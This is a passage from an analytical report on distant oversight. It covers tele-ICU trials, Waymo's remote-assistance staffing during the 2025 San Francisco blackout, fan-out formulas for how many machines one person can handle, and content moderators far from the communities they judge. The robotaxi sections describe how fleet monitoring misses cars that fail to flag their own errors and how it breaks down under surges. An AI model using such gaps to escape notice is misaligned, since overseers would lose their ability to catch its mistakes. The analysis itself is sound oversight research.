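Local doctors may have accepted advice to do what they would have done anyway, or agreed to a plan and then lacked the staff or equipment to carry it out. Counting accepted recommendations also gives a reminder about feeding the same weight as a new diagnosis. An acceptance rate of 74% would be misleading if the rejected quarter included most of the advice that would have changed a patient's treatment.

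The units also got less of the service than planned. Remote rounds covered 68% of eligible patient-days, and 62% of the monthly meetings took place. Almost three-quarters of the patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began. In ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024), Adriano Pereira suggests that some units had too few staff or resources to benefit, and that a remote doctor may need remote nurses, therapists and pharmacists as well.

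TELESCOPE compared a remote specialist with usual care in units that had no specialist leading daily rounds, so it doesn't show how a specialist in the room would have done. Pacheco, Campos and colleagues (2011), in *Daily multidisciplinary rounds reduce ICU length of stay*, reported shorter stays after a private hospital in São Paulo introduced similar rounds on site. This is weak evidence that rounds work only in person, because the study compared one unit before and after the change, and studies of this kind have often found benefits from remote care too.

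### Two studies that reached opposite conclusions

Craig Lilly and colleagues studied seven intensive care units at an academic medical center in Massachusetts before and after it introduced continuous remote monitoring. The remote team reviewed care plans and could step in if a patient was unstable and the bedside staff were slow to respond to an alarm. UMass Medical School's *Remote electronic monitoring helps critically ill patients* (2011) reports lower mortality, fewer preventable complications and shorter stays.

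Eric Thomas and colleagues had found no overall benefit from remote monitoring two years earlier. They compared 2,034 patients from before its introduction with 2,108 from afterward, in six units at five American hospitals. The patients' own doctors decided how much authority to give the remote team. They gave it full authority over treatment for 31% of patients, but for 66% they let it intervene only if the patient's life was in danger. Thomas and colleagues suggested that this limited authority might explain the result.

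Together, the two studies seem to provide strong evidence that a remote team's authority to act matters. Thomas and colleagues also found that sicker patients were more likely to survive with remote monitoring, while less sick patients did no better or even worse. This fits the same explanation, since a team that could usually act only in emergencies would be expected to help mainly the patients who had them.

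Poor access to patient information could also explain this result. Kim, in *Clinical question*, points out that the remote team in the Thomas study could not see doctors' orders or progress notes in real time and received the notes by fax once a day. A remote doctor with full authority but only yesterday's notes might reasonably hesitate to change a treatment.

The raw death rates weaken the contrast further. Hospital mortality fell from 12.0% to 9.9% in the Thomas study and from 13.6% to 11.8% in the Lilly study, so it fell slightly more in the study that found no benefit. The studies reached different conclusions because of how they adjusted for the severity of patients' illness. After adjustment, the Thomas study found no significant difference. The Lilly study's raw figures imply 15% lower odds of death, which became 60% lower after adjustment (an odds ratio of 0.40).

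Lilly and colleagues may have been right to adjust so heavily if their later patients really were much sicker. But a new monitoring system can also make patients look sicker by recording abnormal readings that staff would previously have missed. The death rate would then seem low for such ill patients even if care had not improved.

### Why before-and-after studies look better

Remote care can look effective for other reasons. A hospital that pays for remote monitoring often retrains its staff and rewrites its procedures at the same time. If it bought the system after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway. Hospitals with disappointing results also have less reason to publish them.

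Random assignment deals with most of these problems, since units that improve for other reasons are about equally likely to be in either group. It doesn't prevent researchers from leaving a bad result unpublished, but registering the trial in advance makes a missing result easier to notice.

For years, most of the evidence came from studies without random assignment. *Critical Care telemedicine*, a review by a committee of American critical care specialists, reported "increasingly robust evidence" that remote care was associated with lower mortality, with a ratio of 0.79 for deaths in intensive care. *A multicenter study of ICU telemedicine reengineering of adult critical care*, by Lilly, McLaughlin and colleagues, covered 118,990 patients in 56 units and found that mortality in those units was about 20% lower with remote care. However, only 11,558 of the patients were in the comparison group.

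Broader comparisons have found less benefit. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* describes an analysis of 66,522 ventilated patients that found no significant link between remote care and deaths in hospital. It also describes a national study that matched 132 American hospitals that adopted continuous remote monitoring with 389 similar hospitals that did not. The odds of death within 90 days fell by about 4% in the adopting hospitals relative to the others. The raw death rate rose slightly in both groups, so a before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone would have hidden this benefit and suggested that monitoring did slight harm.

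The national study also fits poorly with the defense of distance as a way to extend the reach of scarce experts. Large urban hospitals benefited the most. In the 21 rural hospitals, where specialists are scarcest, the odds of death rose by an estimated 6% relative to similar hospitals, although that could be due to chance.

Comparisons between patients can mislead in another way. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* (Midega, Hohmann and colleagues) studied 1,680 COVID-19 patients whose units had remote rounds from the same São Paulo hospital that led TELESCOPE. It defined each patient's "coverage" as the number of remote rounds divided by the length of the stay. After adjustment, patients with high coverage had about half the odds of dying in intensive care (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.99). Their stays were also about 83% shorter.

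A doctor on a video call could not shorten stays by 83%. Part of that figure probably comes from the definition of coverage, which the researchers calculated by dividing by the length of stay. Longer stays also include more weekends, when there were no rounds, and this lowers their coverage. The patients with low coverage were also sicker. When Midega and colleagues compared whole units, a unit's coverage had no independent link with deaths or length of stay. TELESCOPE avoided this problem by randomizing units and counting all their patients, however many rounds each one had.

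### A specialist in the unit or on the phone

Nearly all of these studies compare remote help with less help, so they provide little evidence about the effect of physical distance. Kerlin and colleagues (2013) tested presence more directly in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*. For a year at a University of Pennsylvania hospital, they randomly chose the weeks in which a specialist would work in the unit overnight. In the other weeks, the daytime specialists were available by phone at night. Trainee doctors were in the unit every night.

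Among the trial's 1,598 patients, a specialist's presence on the night of admission made no clear difference. Patients left intensive care at about the same rate in both groups (rate ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.09). The risk of dying in intensive care was 1.07 times as high with a specialist in the unit (interval 0.90 to 1.28). The results are consistent with a modest benefit or harm from presence, but show no sign of a large benefit.

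This result is hard to reconcile with the closeness view, because a phone call conveys much less than a video link. The specialist on the phone could not see the patient, had to wait for a call, and had probably been asleep. If being present were essential, the nights with a specialist in the unit should have gone better.

But the specialists on the phone were only physically distant. They worked in the same unit, had seen many of the patients that day, knew the trainees and were in charge of treatment. The trial suggests that physical distance matters little when organizational distance is small and competent doctors are at the bedside. It is much weaker evidence about a remote specialist who has never met the staff, or about a hospital where nobody can carry out complicated instructions.

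The trial offers another explanation for the weak results of remote care. If a specialist in the unit at night adds little to what trainees and nurses already do, a specialist on a screen can't be expected to add much either. A remote service may fail to save lives because patients had little to gain from more expert attention, not because distance made that attention less effective.

### Better care without better survival

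The German ERIC trial shows that remote rounds can at least change what happens at the bedside. *Enhanced Recovery after Intensive Care* describes its design. Groups of intensive care units in and around Berlin all began with ordinary care, then switched at different scheduled times to daily video rounds with specialists from the city's Charité hospital. Researchers can compare each unit with its own past and with units that have not yet switched, which helps separate the effect of the rounds from general trends.

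The rounds focused on eight standards of good care, and staff took a training course on them three months before the rounds started. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* (dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues, 2026) reports that the units met the standards significantly more often with remote rounds, but that the trial found no direct improvement in patients' outcomes.

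The training and the short list of standards may explain why ERIC changed care more than TELESCOPE did. Local staff knew which practices the remote doctor would ask about and had learned how to carry them out. Remote oversight succeeded in the limited sense that the specialists got local staff to follow their recommendations. An overseer in the room would also face the medical question of whether those standards save lives.

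The TECTONICS trial applied remote monitoring to surgery instead of intensive care. At a hospital in St. Louis, a remote team of anesthesia staff watched dozens of operating rooms at once from a "control tower". The team reviewed plans for risky cases, received automatic alerts for problems such as low blood pressure, and messaged or phoned the operating room staff with advice. Each day, a computer randomly selected which rooms would get this support.

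*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) compares outcomes with and without remote support among 71,927 patients. In both groups, 1.8% died within 30 days (relative risk 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.16). Kidney injury affected 7.0% of patients with remote support and 7.1% of those without it. Breathing failure and delirium were also about equally common in the two groups.

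The team had few chances to affect patients' outcomes. It reviewed about a third of the cases in its group and contacted staff about alerts for only about 6% of patients. In a sample of contacts, staff followed the advice about half the time. If alerts led to action for 3% of patients, and that action halved their risk of kidney injury from 7% to 3.5%, the rate for the whole group would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little for even a trial of this size to detect.

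For ethical reasons, the remote team also warned staff in the comparison group when a patient seemed to be in immediate danger. The trial therefore could not measure the value of the most urgent warnings, which may be the best reason to have a remote overseer. Many of the hospital's anesthesia staff took turns in the control tower and may have applied what they learned there to patients in both groups.

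Every patient in TECTONICS already had anesthesia staff in the room, in a hospital with plenty of specialists. The trial is good evidence that a remote team adds little to routine care in such a hospital, but it can't show what would happen if the team replaced on-site staff.

### Why some hospitals listen

Effects can differ widely between hospitals even when the average effect is small. In the national study of 132 adopting hospitals, deaths fell significantly in 16 hospitals and rose significantly in eight. If remote monitoring had no effect anywhere, chance alone should have produced about three of each. Most of these hospitals used the same company's equipment, so differences in technology probably don't explain much of the variation.

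In *Determinants of Intensive Care Unit Telemedicine Effectiveness*, Kahn, Rak and colleagues (2019) investigated what makes remote intensive care effective. They chose hospitals where mortality had changed differently after adopting remote care. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 key factors to predict ICU telemedicine efficacy* reports that the researchers spent 460 hours observing six remote centers and ten of the units those centers served, and conducted 222 interviews and 18 focus groups.

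They found that leaders influenced how well a service worked by deciding what it was for, settling conflicts and building relationships between the two teams. Its success also depended on whether bedside staff thought it was useful and understood what the remote team did. Organizational factors mattered too, including how much the hospital allowed the remote team to do, how it introduced new employees to the service, and whether some clinicians worked in both places.

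Authority is only one item on this list, and most of the others concern organizational distance. A nurse who has worked with the remote doctor at the bedside knows who is speaking, and the doctor knows what equipment the unit has. Hospitals can arrange for remote doctors and nurses to work together at the bedside without moving the remote center closer.

Nurses described similar conditions in *Communication and role clarity inform TeleICU use*, a smaller study based on interviews with 19 bedside nurses and 13 remote nurses in one program. Use of the remote service varied where communication was poor or roles were unclear. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded early work on the St. Louis control tower, also says in *The Anesthesiology Control Tower* that the tower can't have any effect unless clinicians in the operating rooms accept it.

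This evidence can suggest explanations but is poor at testing them. With ten units and dozens of possible factors, some factors will match the results by chance. Success may also lead staff to accept the service, since they are more likely to value one that has just helped a patient. *ICU telemedicine why qualitative research matters* adds that nine of the ten units had some specialists at the bedside, so the findings may not apply to hospitals without any.

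Acceptance alone is also a poor guide to whether a service works. In *Survey to evaluate clinical benefits and acceptance*, 30 staff at ten sites in four countries mostly trusted their remote center and felt well supported by it. TELESCOPE's local teams accepted three-quarters of the advice they got, but their patients did not clearly benefit.

### Does authority decide?

Kalvelage and colleagues' (2021) review of earlier studies supports the theory that remote care works when the remote team has authority. Its title states that decision-making authority "reduces mortality and length of stay". But most studies of remote intensive care did not use random assignment, and the studies in which the remote team had the most authority are mostly not the ones with the strongest designs.

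| Study | What the remote team could do | Random assignment | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly | Step in when bedside staff were slow to respond | No | Lower |
| Thomas | Intervene only in emergencies for two-thirds of patients | No | No clear change |
| ERIC | Hold daily video rounds | Yes | No clear change |
| TELESCOPE | Advise on weekday rounds | Yes | No clear change |
| TECTONICS | Send advice to the operating room | Yes | No clear change |
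| Kerlin | Direct care by phone | Yes | No clear difference from being in the unit |

Authority might explain why Lilly and colleagues found a benefit and the Brazilian and St. Louis trials did not. The weaker design of the Lilly study could explain the difference equally well. Continuous monitoring might also explain it, since a team that watches all night can catch problems that a morning round would miss. But the St. Louis trial, TECTONICS, included continuous monitoring and found no benefit, although its patients already had close attention.

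To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give every unit the same remote team, cameras and alerts, and randomly choose the units where the team can give orders. None of these trials did that. Such a trial would carry some risk, because a remote doctor with authority can order the wrong treatment for a patient whom the bedside nurse understands better. More intervention does not always help. In the Thomas study, less sick patients did no better, or did worse, with remote monitoring.

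Studies of intensive care have so far given little support to the idea that distance itself does harm. The only trial that compared an on-site specialist with a remote one found no clear difference. That result gives some support to the advocates of reach, but they also claimed that remote experts would save lives where experts are scarce, and the randomized trials have not shown this. The stand-in view fits the evidence best, mainly because results vary so much between hospitals with similar equipment. However, its supporters have not yet shown that giving a remote team more authority would improve the results.

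The next large trial, TELESCOPE 2, won't settle that question either. It ran in 25 Brazilian units from January 2024 to January 2026, and its statisticians published their analysis plan in October 2026, before any results. Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, write that the new service supplements the daily rounds with remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, frequent meetings with hospital managers, and a channel for urgent questions. The trial tests whether more support and closer contact help, but the remote team still makes recommendations and the local staff decide whether to follow them.

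## One control centre for many vehicles

A driverless taxi has no staff on board, whereas remote intensive care always has someone at the bedside. The company's remote staff are therefore the taxi's only overseers, and a small team covers the whole fleet. This makes robotaxis a good test of the fourth crux, whether pooling many systems under one team helps the team or overloads it.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan. The rest worked in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo supervises them through contractors. In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that a car may request something as simple as a check of whether it is clean or as complicated as a suggested path around an obstacle. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits,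 and McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

Nobody watches Waymo's cars between requests for help. Waymo also measures its remote assistants partly on how quickly they handle each request, which gives them little reason to look for problems outside the request.

### Only the car can ask

This arrangement leaves noticing, the first of the four links, to the car. An assistant can catch a problem only if the car detects its own uncertainty. Suppose a fleet is about to make 100 mistakes and the cars detect uncertainty in 60 of those cases. A team that answered every question correctly and instantly would prevent those 60 mistakes. The other 40 would still happen, even with a better video feed or a nearby control room, because no human would see them beforehand.

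Hub nurses in intensive care also rely on alerts, but a blood pressure monitor raises the alarm whether or not the bedside staff have doubts. At Waymo, the driving system itself decides whether to call for help, even when it may be wrong.

This problem is worse in new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars, now in 15 American cities, keep encountering situations they have "no script to handle". A car that detects an unfamiliar scene can still stop and request help. The danger is greater when it misclassifies the scene as familiar, because then it has no reason to stop.

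Other companies work in much the same way. Tesla told Markey that its assistants watch a queue of help requests and can't connect to a car whenever they like. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but join in only when a car requests help. This makes sense because a person watching 43 video feeds would see very little of any of them, and people are bad at watching even one uneventful feed. The companies also log what their assistants do and audit some of it afterward, but auditing the assistants' answers can't reveal when a car should have requested help and didn't.

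### What the companies disclose

Nobody outside the companies knows how often their cars request remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all of them refused to answer.

McNamara gave two reasons for Waymo's refusal. He said the figures are trade secrets, because competitors could learn from them how Waymo's engineering is progressing. He also said the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. He added that the number of requests per mile has fallen over time.

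The second reason is partly persuasive, but it supports publishing a better number. Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude questions that had no effect on the plan, but Waymo kept it confidential too.

Without such figures, one assistant for every 43 cars could be more than enough or dangerously few. If assistants are busy 80% of the time and each request takes a minute, the average car needs a person about once every 54 minutes. If each request takes 20 seconds instead, it needs one about every 18 minutes. Both are compatible with what Waymo has published.

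Waymo, the only one of the seven with assistants overseas, was the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driver's license, according to Markey's office. McNamara replied that the staff in the Philippines hold a local license, have a clean driving record, pass an English test and learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Waymo retrains them every six months. Markey's office does not accept a foreign license as a substitute, because traffic rules differ between countries. Neither side has published error rates for the American and Filipino assistants. Waymo must be able to calculate them, since it measures how often its assistants answer correctly. Comparing the two groups on the same types of question would be more informative than either argument.

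Members of both parties have objected to overseas staff. Rep. Buddy Carter, a Republican from Georgia, asked the transportation secretary in February to investigate the use of such staff (Office of Rep. Buddy Carter, 2026), and Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in March to investigate remote assistance in general. In August, the trucking company Bot Auto committed to using assistants based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*).

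### How pooling shortens the wait, and when it stops working

The case for pooling rests on simple mathematics. Suppose two separate help desks have one person each. Requests arrive at random, take a minute on average, and keep each person busy 80% of the time. If each person is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait in minutes is *u*/(1 − *u*), which is 0.8/0.2, or 4 minutes. Callers wait this long even though each person is free a fifth of the time, because one desk can have a line while the other has nobody to serve.

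If the two people share a single line, they do the same amount of work, but a caller waits only when both are busy. The average wait becomes *u*²/(1 − *u*²), which is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8 minutes. With 70 people sharing one line, each still busy 80% of the time, the average wait falls to about a fifth of a second.

One advantage of remote work is that assistants can help cars in any city, so a company can put them in one large pool. If it kept a small team in each city instead, some teams would sit idle while others fell behind.

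But the formulas assume that requests arrive independently. Suppose instead that something makes all 3,000 cars send a request within the same ten minutes, and that each of the 70 people clears one request a minute. They clear 700 requests in that time and need about 33 more minutes to clear the 2,300 cars still waiting.

| Illustrative case | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate desks, one person each | 4 minutes | Varies |
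| One shared desk, two people | 1.8 minutes | Varies |
| One shared desk, 70 people | 0.2 seconds | Varies |
| 3,000 cars ask within ten minutes, 70 people | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |

The company would need 300 people to keep up with the surge. On an ordinary day, 70 people are busy 80% of the time, so 300 would be busy less than 20% of the time.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo faced such a surge on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At a public hearing in January, the company refused to say how many of its cars had stopped. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the number and a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

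Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that they may go. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

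Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some later accounts mistook the stops for cars and described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

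SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most were reported between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Emergency dispatchers who needed cars moved called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

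The hotline has its own staff and call queue, but it became overloaded in the same few hours as remote assistance. A company that plans for each surge separately will underestimate how often it has to handle both at once.

The arithmetic of pooling doesn't fully explain the delays. A car presumably doesn't send a second request while it waits for an answer to the first, so no more than 829 requests could have been waiting at once. If 70 assistants had each handled one request a minute, they would have cleared even that many in 12 minutes. Either fewer assistants were available that evening, each request took longer than a minute, or something else held up the cars. Waymo has published neither the number of requests nor the number of assistants on duty.

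Several other things may have gone wrong. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an assistant can't help a car that has lost its connection. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody then has to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car and returns to the pool. Sometimes assistants can't move a car at all, as a deputy fire chief told the city's supervisors in March. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the blackout, and firefighters and other emergency workers moved at least two more by hand.

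This last point supports the argument for keeping overseers close. The remote team depended on people at the scene to finish its work, and some of them were needed to fight fires.

It is much less clear that the assistants' location mattered. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location "had no implications" for what happened, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). He was probably right about delay, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that waits for minutes. An assistant in San Francisco might have seen the blackout through a window, but a manager could also have told staff in the Philippines about it.

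The more serious failure was that nobody with the power to change the cars' behavior responded in time to the pattern across the fleet. The lights had been out for about five hours when the backlog began. Each assistant saw one car at one dark intersection, so only someone watching the totals could see that hundreds of cars were sending the same request for the same reason. A central team is better placed to notice this than any on-site overseer would be. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

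Waymo's remedies fit this diagnosis. Staff now get an alert when questions about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer questions. One decision then replaces hundreds of identical ones, but a wrong decision also affects hundreds of cars, and fewer people check what each car does. During the December blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some intersections, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would have been a mistake.

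Another way to manage the load is to limit demand. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service when there are too many requests. Waymo did something similar in San Francisco, but only after almost an hour of unusually high demand, when many cars were already stuck. It says it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave a formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), based on neglect tolerance and interaction effort. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction effort is how much of a person's time it then needs.

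Fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE

A car that runs for 42 minutes on its own and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 43, meaning one person could look after 43 such cars by attending to each in turn. Waymo's average ratio is also 43 cars to one person.

The formula gives an upper limit, and a team working at that limit would fail. Working at the limit leaves the operator no free time, so it is possible only if the cars' requests arrive one after another in perfect order. When requests arrive at random, the wait grows without bound as *u* approaches 1. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell later extended the formula to include the time that machines spend waiting because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't yet realized that they need attention.

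Fan-out also depends on conditions that can change for every car at once. Suppose a blackout cuts neglect tolerance from 42 minutes to 4, because the cars keep reaching traffic lights that have lost power. Fan-out drops from 43 to 5, and a team that was just large enough before would need almost nine times as many people.

A third omission matters more for safety than for traffic. Olsen and Goodrich define neglect tolerance by how long the robot's performance stays acceptable, but a company that relies on requests observes how long the car goes before requesting help. An overconfident car rarely requests help, so it seems to have a high neglect tolerance and its fan-out looks excellent. A company that set staffing levels from request rates alone would assign the fewest overseers to the cars that are worst at detecting their own mistakes.

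Cars that need less help can also make a surge worse, because the company may employ fewer assistants per car. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At one assistant for every 43 cars, it would then need about 465 assistants on duty. But McNamara expects requests per mile to keep falling and says that staffing will change accordingly. If each car needs half as much help and Waymo employs half as many assistants per car, ordinary waits will stay short, but a blackout that makes every car request help at once will take about twice as long to clear.

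### Rules on staffing and remote operators

Governments have mostly avoided limiting how many vehicles one person may cover. Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, and the BUILD America 250 Act would only have a committee consider limits. Cummings, of George Mason University, argues that the San Francisco blackout shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

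American lawmakers have been more active on emergencies. Texas introduced rules in 2026 that require companies to have a license and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced in July, which would set national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from getting in the way of emergency services. San Francisco wants California to require companies to test their emergency plans with local agencies, and to set stricter requirements for larger fleets.

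German and British law both assign responsibility for overseeing driverless vehicles. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers it proposes. The act doesn't set the number of vehicles per supervisor. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators responsible for both detecting and responding to problems during driverless journeys. A duty to detect problems is harder to meet by just waiting for alerts from the vehicle, although an operator might meet it with separate monitoring software instead of more people.

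The Chinese transport ministry's 2023 safety guidelines call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. A further national standard will apply from July 2027, but the requirements reported in The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) concern the vehicles, which must match the safety of human drivers and have safe procedures for switching automated driving on and off.

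At the Chinese ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. A team of that size would easily handle the imagined surge of 300 requests a minute. But on an ordinary day it would have the same work as the 70, and if those 70 were busy 80% of the time, the 1,000 would be busy less than 6% of the time. They would be poorly prepared to take over suddenly, for the same reasons as people who passively watch a reliable machine. A fixed ratio also doesn't let a company use fewer people if its cars need less help, and it doesn't guarantee that the extra people have the tools to move a stuck car.

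California has regulated the wait instead. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires companies from July 1, 2026 to have a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds. A company can comply by hiring more people, keeping a reserve on call or reducing how often cars get stuck. The rule covers calls from emergency workers but not requests from the cars, and a quick answer is of little use if the person who picks up can't move the vehicle. But a dispatcher can check the response time by timing a call, which isn't true of a staffing ratio or a company's account of its own delays.

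## Content moderation far from the community it judges

A content moderator, who decides whether posts break a platform's rules, sees the same words and pictures as the people who will read them, and a short delay makes no difference. Poor cameras and slow networks therefore can't explain much when a distant moderator gets a post wrong. The distance between moderators and the people they judge is mostly one of culture, language and employer, so moderation is a good place to begin on the fifth crux, whether organizational distance leaves overseers ignorant or makes them independent.

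### Volunteers, in-house teams and contractors

Robyn Caplan, in *Content or Context Moderation* (2018), used interviews with ten major platforms to distinguish three ways of organizing moderation. On "community-reliant" platforms such as Reddit and Wikimedia, a small company team sets the overall policy, and volunteers enforce it and develop norms for their communities. "Artisanal" platforms such as Vimeo and Patreon have small in-house teams that review posts by hand and work closely with the people who write the rules. "Industrial" platforms such as Facebook rely on a global workforce and a lot of automation, and one team writes the rules while another applies them.

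Caplan found that each arrangement strikes a different balance between judging posts in context and treating them consistently. A company can also use more than one arrangement. Facebook is the standard example of the industrial type, but Seering's *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* (2020) counts Facebook Groups among the places where users moderate each other.

Most industrial moderators work for outside contractors. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) report that Facebook has more than 15,000 outsourced moderators, who review about 3 million posts a day. Moderators told the researchers they had to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day or lose income, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds per case in an eight-hour day with an hour's break. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure mentions a worker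 in the Philippines with a daily quota of 25,000 pictures, or about a second each.

It also reports that Facebook expects its contractors to be right at least 95% of the time. At 95% accuracy, they would make 150,000 mistakes a day across 3 million posts.

An outsourced moderator who misses a threat may not have understood it, or may have had only 30 seconds to review the post. To find out how much cultural distance matters, researchers need people inside and outside the community to judge the same posts without having to meet a quota.

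### Insiders and outsiders read the same tweets

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared how two local people and two social work students labeled the same 1,851 tweets for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets, all with images, came from 173 users in the online network of a teenage gang member in Chicago. A violence prevention organization chose the local people for their knowledge of the area. Before labeling, the students received training that included the history of local gang rivalries, a week of observing 20 of the users, and 100 practice tweets.

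| Share of tweets given each label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Local expert 1 | Local expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The two pairs largely agreed about loss and substance use. On aggression, they disagreed about 19% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those cases the experts saw aggression and the students did not. These figures imply that the students flagged only about a quarter of the tweets that at least one expert considered aggressive.

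Hand gestures accounted for many of the disagreements. The experts could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's sign, which claims membership, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. The pairs disagreed about aggression in 42% of the tweets that showed a hand gesture. The students were no more likely to see aggression in these tweets than in others. The experts also recognized that a handmade card came from prison and that the faces in a drawing were local rappers who had been killed.

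The students disagreed with each other about aggression in only 5.7% of tweets, mainly because both rarely saw any. A company that checked its moderators by having two outsiders review the same posts would have found 94% agreement and might have concluded that its moderation was accurate. Hiring more outsiders would not have revealed the problem.

The students' ignorance may explain only part of the gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts flagged more tweets because a missed threat could cost the life of someone they knew, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing stereotypes about young Black people. The experts may have needed less evidence to call a tweet aggressive, as well as being better at recognizing aggression. There were no agreed answers to check the labels against, and the experts disagreed with each other on 13.4% of the tweets. Each group had only two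 people, so some of the difference could also come from the individuals rather than their backgrounds.

Outsiders can also see problems that insiders don't. When the pairs disagreed about whether to label a tweet showing a joint as substance use, the students had nearly always applied the label. A moderator from outside a community could therefore both miss real threats and penalize harmless posts.

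### The right language and the wrong dialect

Companies often treat everyone who speaks a language as if they shared a culture. Elswah and colleagues studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and found that moderators routinely judged posts in dialects other than their own. A Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf. Contractors in Kenya hired few Tanzanians, mainly to avoid arranging visas, so Kenyans reviewed most posts from both countries. Some moderators of Tamil content saw only a machine translation into English and weren't told the original language.

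Training did little to make up for this. It usually lasted two weeks, about as long as the Chicago students' training, but used mostly Western examples, such as posts from American celebrities' pages.

Elswah and colleagues could not measure how many mistakes resulted. In their survey of 562 frequent social media users, 41% said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The share ranged from 22% among Kiswahili users to 58% among Tamil users. These figures are not error rates, because some of the posts presumably did break the rules. They also leave out harmful posts that stayed up, which may be the bigger problem in some languages. Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they posted in Quechua rather than Spanish because platforms often didn't moderate Quechua posts.

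The consultancy BSR had access to internal data when it reviewed Meta's moderation of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Its 2022 review concluded that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and more often left up Hebrew content that broke the rules. But BSR published no error rates. It said the data were not good enough to disclose, and nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules.

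BSR says the wrongful removals may have happened partly because Meta did not send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. It asked Meta to investigate this, so the review is weaker evidence about dialect than about the overall pattern. Other causes had little to do with who reviewed the posts. For example, a Palestinian reviewer would also have had to apply Meta's rules on dangerous organizations, which drew on American terrorism law and made no exception for praising Hamas for something it did as the government of Gaza.

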